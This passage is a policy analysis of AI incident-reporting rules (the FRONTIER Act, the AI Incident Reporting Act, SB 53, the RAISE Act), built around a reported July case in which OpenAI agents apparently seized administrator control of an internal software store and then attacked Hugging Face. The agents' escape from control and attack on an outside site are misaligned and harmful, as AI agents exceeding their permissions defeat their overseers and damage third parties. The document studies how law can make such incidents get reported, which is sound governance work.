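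The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws by making any theft of weights and any loss of control reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four categories require no harm. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had not advanced by September.

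The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear how many of OpenAI's 80 or more cases it would cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress has had this problem before. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but a reportable incident still had no settled definition by June 2026.

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), describes the behaviour in more detail. A developer would have to report a model that tried to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access. The developer would also have to report some near misses, where only luck or someone else's actions prevented a serious threat to public safety. PYMNTS reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, sees it as an early-warning system.

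The table compares the deadlines. The last column applies them as if the clock had started on 5 July, when OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store.

| Rule | Report goes to | Normal deadline | Status | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force | 20 July |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 | 8 July |
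| EU code of practice | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary | 10 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Bill | 8 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Bill | 12 July |

The events of 5 July might not have qualified under any of these rules. But if they had, a 72-hour deadline would have expired three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An official could then have asked OpenAI why it had restarted its tests, though it is far from certain that anyone would have understood the danger in time.

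The event that triggers a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, and OpenAI could say that it discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period begins when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That wording makes it harder for a company to benefit from failing to understand its own alerts.

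The FRONTIER Act would also replace much of the state system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties of this kind, and that it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. General laws would still apply, including the unfair-competition law that California is using against OpenAI.

### Four ways to protect reporting

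A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if doing so costs less than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of discovery. The law can make reporting cheaper or hiding an incident more expensive. Each of the four methods below already exists in some industry.

#### Lower penalties for prompt reports

Under a policy that the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company can avoid prosecution if it reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. It must report the crime before the government is about to find out, and it still has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. It can lose the promise of leniency if the crime was especially serious or if the company has a recent record of similar crimes.

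When the department first tried a version of this policy for foreign bribery, it received 30 voluntary disclosures in 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. The increase is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and nobody knows how many bribes companies continued to hide.

Under the policy, a disclosure does not count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the department. A legislature that made AI incident reporting compulsory would therefore need to write any penalty discount into the reporting law itself.

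The Environmental Protection Agency's programme for companies that disclose their own violations encourages them to look for violations as well as report them. The agency waives all of the punitive part of the penalty if a company found the violation through a systematic audit, but only 75% if it found the violation another way. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), a study of the programme, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, though some may have been trying to improve already.

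#### Heavier penalties for concealment

The FRONTIER Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, and Moran's bill allows $2 million. A developer that missed the FRONTIER deadline by 100 days could owe $100 million. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the expected penalty would be $10 million, compared with at most $100,000 under SB 53.

Daily penalties can discourage a developer that has already missed the deadline from confessing. At $1 million a day, a developer that confesses on day 100 may owe $100 million for certain. If it says nothing and has a 10% chance of being caught on day 200, its expected penalty is $20 million. The law would need to offer a discount for late confessions, smaller than the discount for prompt ones, so that the developer still has a reason to confess.

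A maximum fine can be set too low, as it was in US car safety law. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the most the regulator could demand, for failing to report a deadly ignition defect on time. Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The fine probably contributed less to the increase than the deaths, the congressional hearings and General Motors' rush to clear its backlog. Congress tripled the maximum in 2015.

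Slabe thinks a developer that misses a reporting deadline could be liable regardless of what anyone there knew or intended. The state would then not have to prove a cover-up, but a company that missed the deadline out of confusion would be treated the same as one that acted dishonestly.

#### Limits on using reports as evidence

CIRCIA, a 2022 cyber incident law, will require companies in critical industries to report serious attacks to a federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. Nobody can use the report as evidence against the company, and regulators cannot base an enforcement action on information learned only from it. If a company does not report, the agency can subpoena it, and prosecutors and regulators can use what it then hands over. The protection covers the report and its drafts, but not server logs and emails that the company would have had without the report. As of June 2026,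 the government had not settled what companies must report, so there were no results to measure.

Moran's bill has similar protections. If it had been in force and OpenAI had reported its losses of control to the Commerce Department, California could not have used those reports in its lawsuit. The state would have had to prove the incidents from other evidence. SB 53 protects developers much less. It exempts their reports from public-records requests, but its reporting section does not stop the attorney general from using them in court. The equivalent section of the FRONTIER Act does not prevent this either.

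Evidence from medicine suggests that such limits may reassure companies less than their designers hope. Many American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a lawsuit. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice claims, and that claims against non-surgeons became more likely. One explanation is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong, and their lawyers can then look for other proof. A report that leads investigators to a developer's logs could have the same effect.

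#### Confidential reports to a body that does not punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

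If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The system has collected about two million reports. It clearly persuades people to report, but nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons at the same time. NASA cautions that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to send in.

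NASA's system mainly protects individuals. Engineers at AI developers have no licence to lose, so an AI version would need to protect them from dismissal instead. Removing a company's name from a report would also not hide its identity well, because there are only a few large AI developers. Anyone who read in July about hundreds of agents attacking a website that hosts AI models would have recognised an anonymised report of that attack.

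The FRONTIER Act looks more like the FAA's 1975 programme than NASA's. The Under Secretary would both write the rules and receive the reports, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies and then sue for penalties.

### How whistleblowers change the decision

If the penalty for concealing an incident is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a developer faces an expected penalty of $5 million and will report only if reporting costs less than that. If whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 40%, the threshold rises to $20 million. Without whistleblowers, the state would have to raise the penalty for concealment to $200 million to get the same result.

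The effect is even greater if publicity would cost the developer another $10 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, the developer would not report even if doing so removed the whole penalty, but at 40% it would report if doing so reduced the penalty to $14 million or less.

The 40% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often employees of AI developers would report a hidden incident. But the programme could work without paying many rewards. If managers expect an employee to report an incident, they have a reason to report it first, which leaves nothing hidden for a whistleblower to expose.

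### What could undo this?

A developer could respond by telling fewer employees about an incident. Suppose there is a 10% chance that outsiders discover the incident, and eight employees know about it, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The total chance of discovery is then about 40%. If managers tell only two employees, the chance drops to about 19%, and the developer will report the incident only if reporting costs less than about $9.4 million.

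SB 53 requires large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, but staff cannot raise concerns about alerts they never see. A law could require developers to send every serious alert to a named group that includes safety staff. This would also be good engineering, since OpenAI's warnings before the July attack were spread among several teams.

Searching less for intrusions is harder to prevent, because a penalty for concealment applies only to intrusions the developer knows about. A developer might have three old intrusions that nobody has noticed, as Anthropic had. If each one costs $5 million in damages and penalties once reported, finding and reporting all three through a review of old logs will cost the developer $15 million. If it never looks, and outsiders have a 10% chance of finding each intrusion, it expects to pay only $1.5 million.

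Waiving the penalty for incidents that a systematic review finds, as the environmental programme does, would help. The law can also require a minimum amount of searching. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law does not specify its contents, companies gain by skipping it or doing it badly. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual outside audit, but the auditor would check a developer against its own published framework. A developer that had promised few log reviews could pass unless the Commerce Department, which would write minimum standards, required more.

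A third response is to report everything. Moran's bill would bar any government from using information a developer submitted to bring an enforcement action against that developer. A careless developer might therefore submit every log it had, then argue that any case against it relied on its own report. The bill preserves liability that can be established from information "obtained independently of the report". Courts would have to decide whether a log meets that test if investigators learned of it only through the report.

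Heavy penalties for failing to report incidents can also bury important reports among trivial ones. American banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters, face large fines for failing to report suspicious transactions. They filed 4.6 million reports in 2023. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how excessive fines can lead banks to report so many harmless transactions that the authorities struggle to pick out the criminal ones. For AI, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and requiring a rapid response only for the most severe incidents.

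### One scheme and three developers

The following scheme combines most of these ideas. The amounts are illustrative.

- A developer must report any escape by its agents, and any theft of its model weights, within 72 hours of its staff learning the facts. It must warn known victims at the same time.
- The report goes to a safety office that cannot bring cases. Nobody can use the report as evidence, but the office tells a separate enforcement agency that an incident occurred, and the agency can demand the developer's logs.
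- The developer compensates victims however careful it was.
- A careless developer that reports on time pays a $10 million penalty. The penalty is waived if a systematic review of old logs uncovered the incident.
- A developer that conceals an incident pays $50 million, and an employee who exposes it receives 10% of the penalty.

Suppose an incident does $5 million of harm, and there is a 40% chance that a concealed incident comes to light.

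| | Careful developer that reports | Careless developer that reports | Developer that conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages to the victim | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million if caught |
| Penalty to the state | None | $10 million | $50 million if caught |
| Average cost to the developer | $5 million | $15 million | $22 million |
| Whistleblower reward | None | None | $5 million if an employee exposed it |
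| When the victim learns | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | When someone exposes it, if anyone does |
| What the public learns | An anonymised account of what went wrong | The same, plus a penalty decision naming the developer | The full findings if caught, otherwise nothing |

The careless developer saves $7 million on average by reporting, but it still pays $10 million more than the careful one. A careful developer that the agency wrongly judged careless would pay $15 million, which is less than the average cost of concealment.

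Whistleblowers make the most difference to the careless developer. If the chance of discovery fell to 10%, concealment would cost only $5.5 million on average. The careful developer would still narrowly prefer to report, which would cost it $5 million, but the careless one would hide the incident. If publicity cost another $10 million, both would report when the chance of discovery was 40%, though the careless developer would save only $1 million by doing so. Both would stay silent if the chance was 10%.

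Compensating victims regardless of fault is the most disputed part of the scheme. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would pay nothing and so would be even more willing to report, but the victim would bear the whole loss.

The scheme should pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty only if the company misses its reporting deadline. Otherwise, an employee who could earn $5 million by exposing an incident might rush to the government on the first day, before the company had a chance to report it. Employees who report dangerous tests before an incident occurs would get nothing under these rules, so they would need a separate reward, such as a payment from a public fund.

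The enforcement agency must also be able to act on the fact that a report exists. Under CIRCIA's stricter protection, a careless developer could escape the $10 million penalty by being the first to report its own incident to the government. The scheme protects what the developer writes in the report but leaves the logs open to investigators, so some developers will worry, correctly, that reporting could lead to an investigation. The discount has to be large enough to make up for that risk.

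Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to help. Arnold and Llerena argue that such experts, including employees of rival developers, helped everyone understand the July attack because the discussion was public. An anonymised account published months later would have been much less useful to them. The safety office could release technical details sooner, once the developer had fixed the weakness, but it could not keep the developer's name secret in a case as distinctive as that one.

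The July attack does not fit neatly into any of the three columns. OpenAI had a serious warning by 5 July, but the leaders responsible did not understand it. If the law treated every missed deadline as concealment, OpenAI would owe $50 million for that misunderstanding. Treating the failure only as carelessness would lower the penalty to $10 million, but it would also give every developer that hid an incident a reason to claim it had been confused.

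An intermediate penalty for missing the reporting deadline could deal with both problems, but it would have to be at least $32.5 million. A careless developer that reports pays $15 million in all. One that ignores its alerts has a 40% chance of being discovered, and would then pay the penalty plus $5 million in damages. With a $32.5 million penalty, it would also pay $15 million on average. That is severe for an honest mistake, but it would give developers a strong reason to make sure that whoever is on call can recognise an escape.
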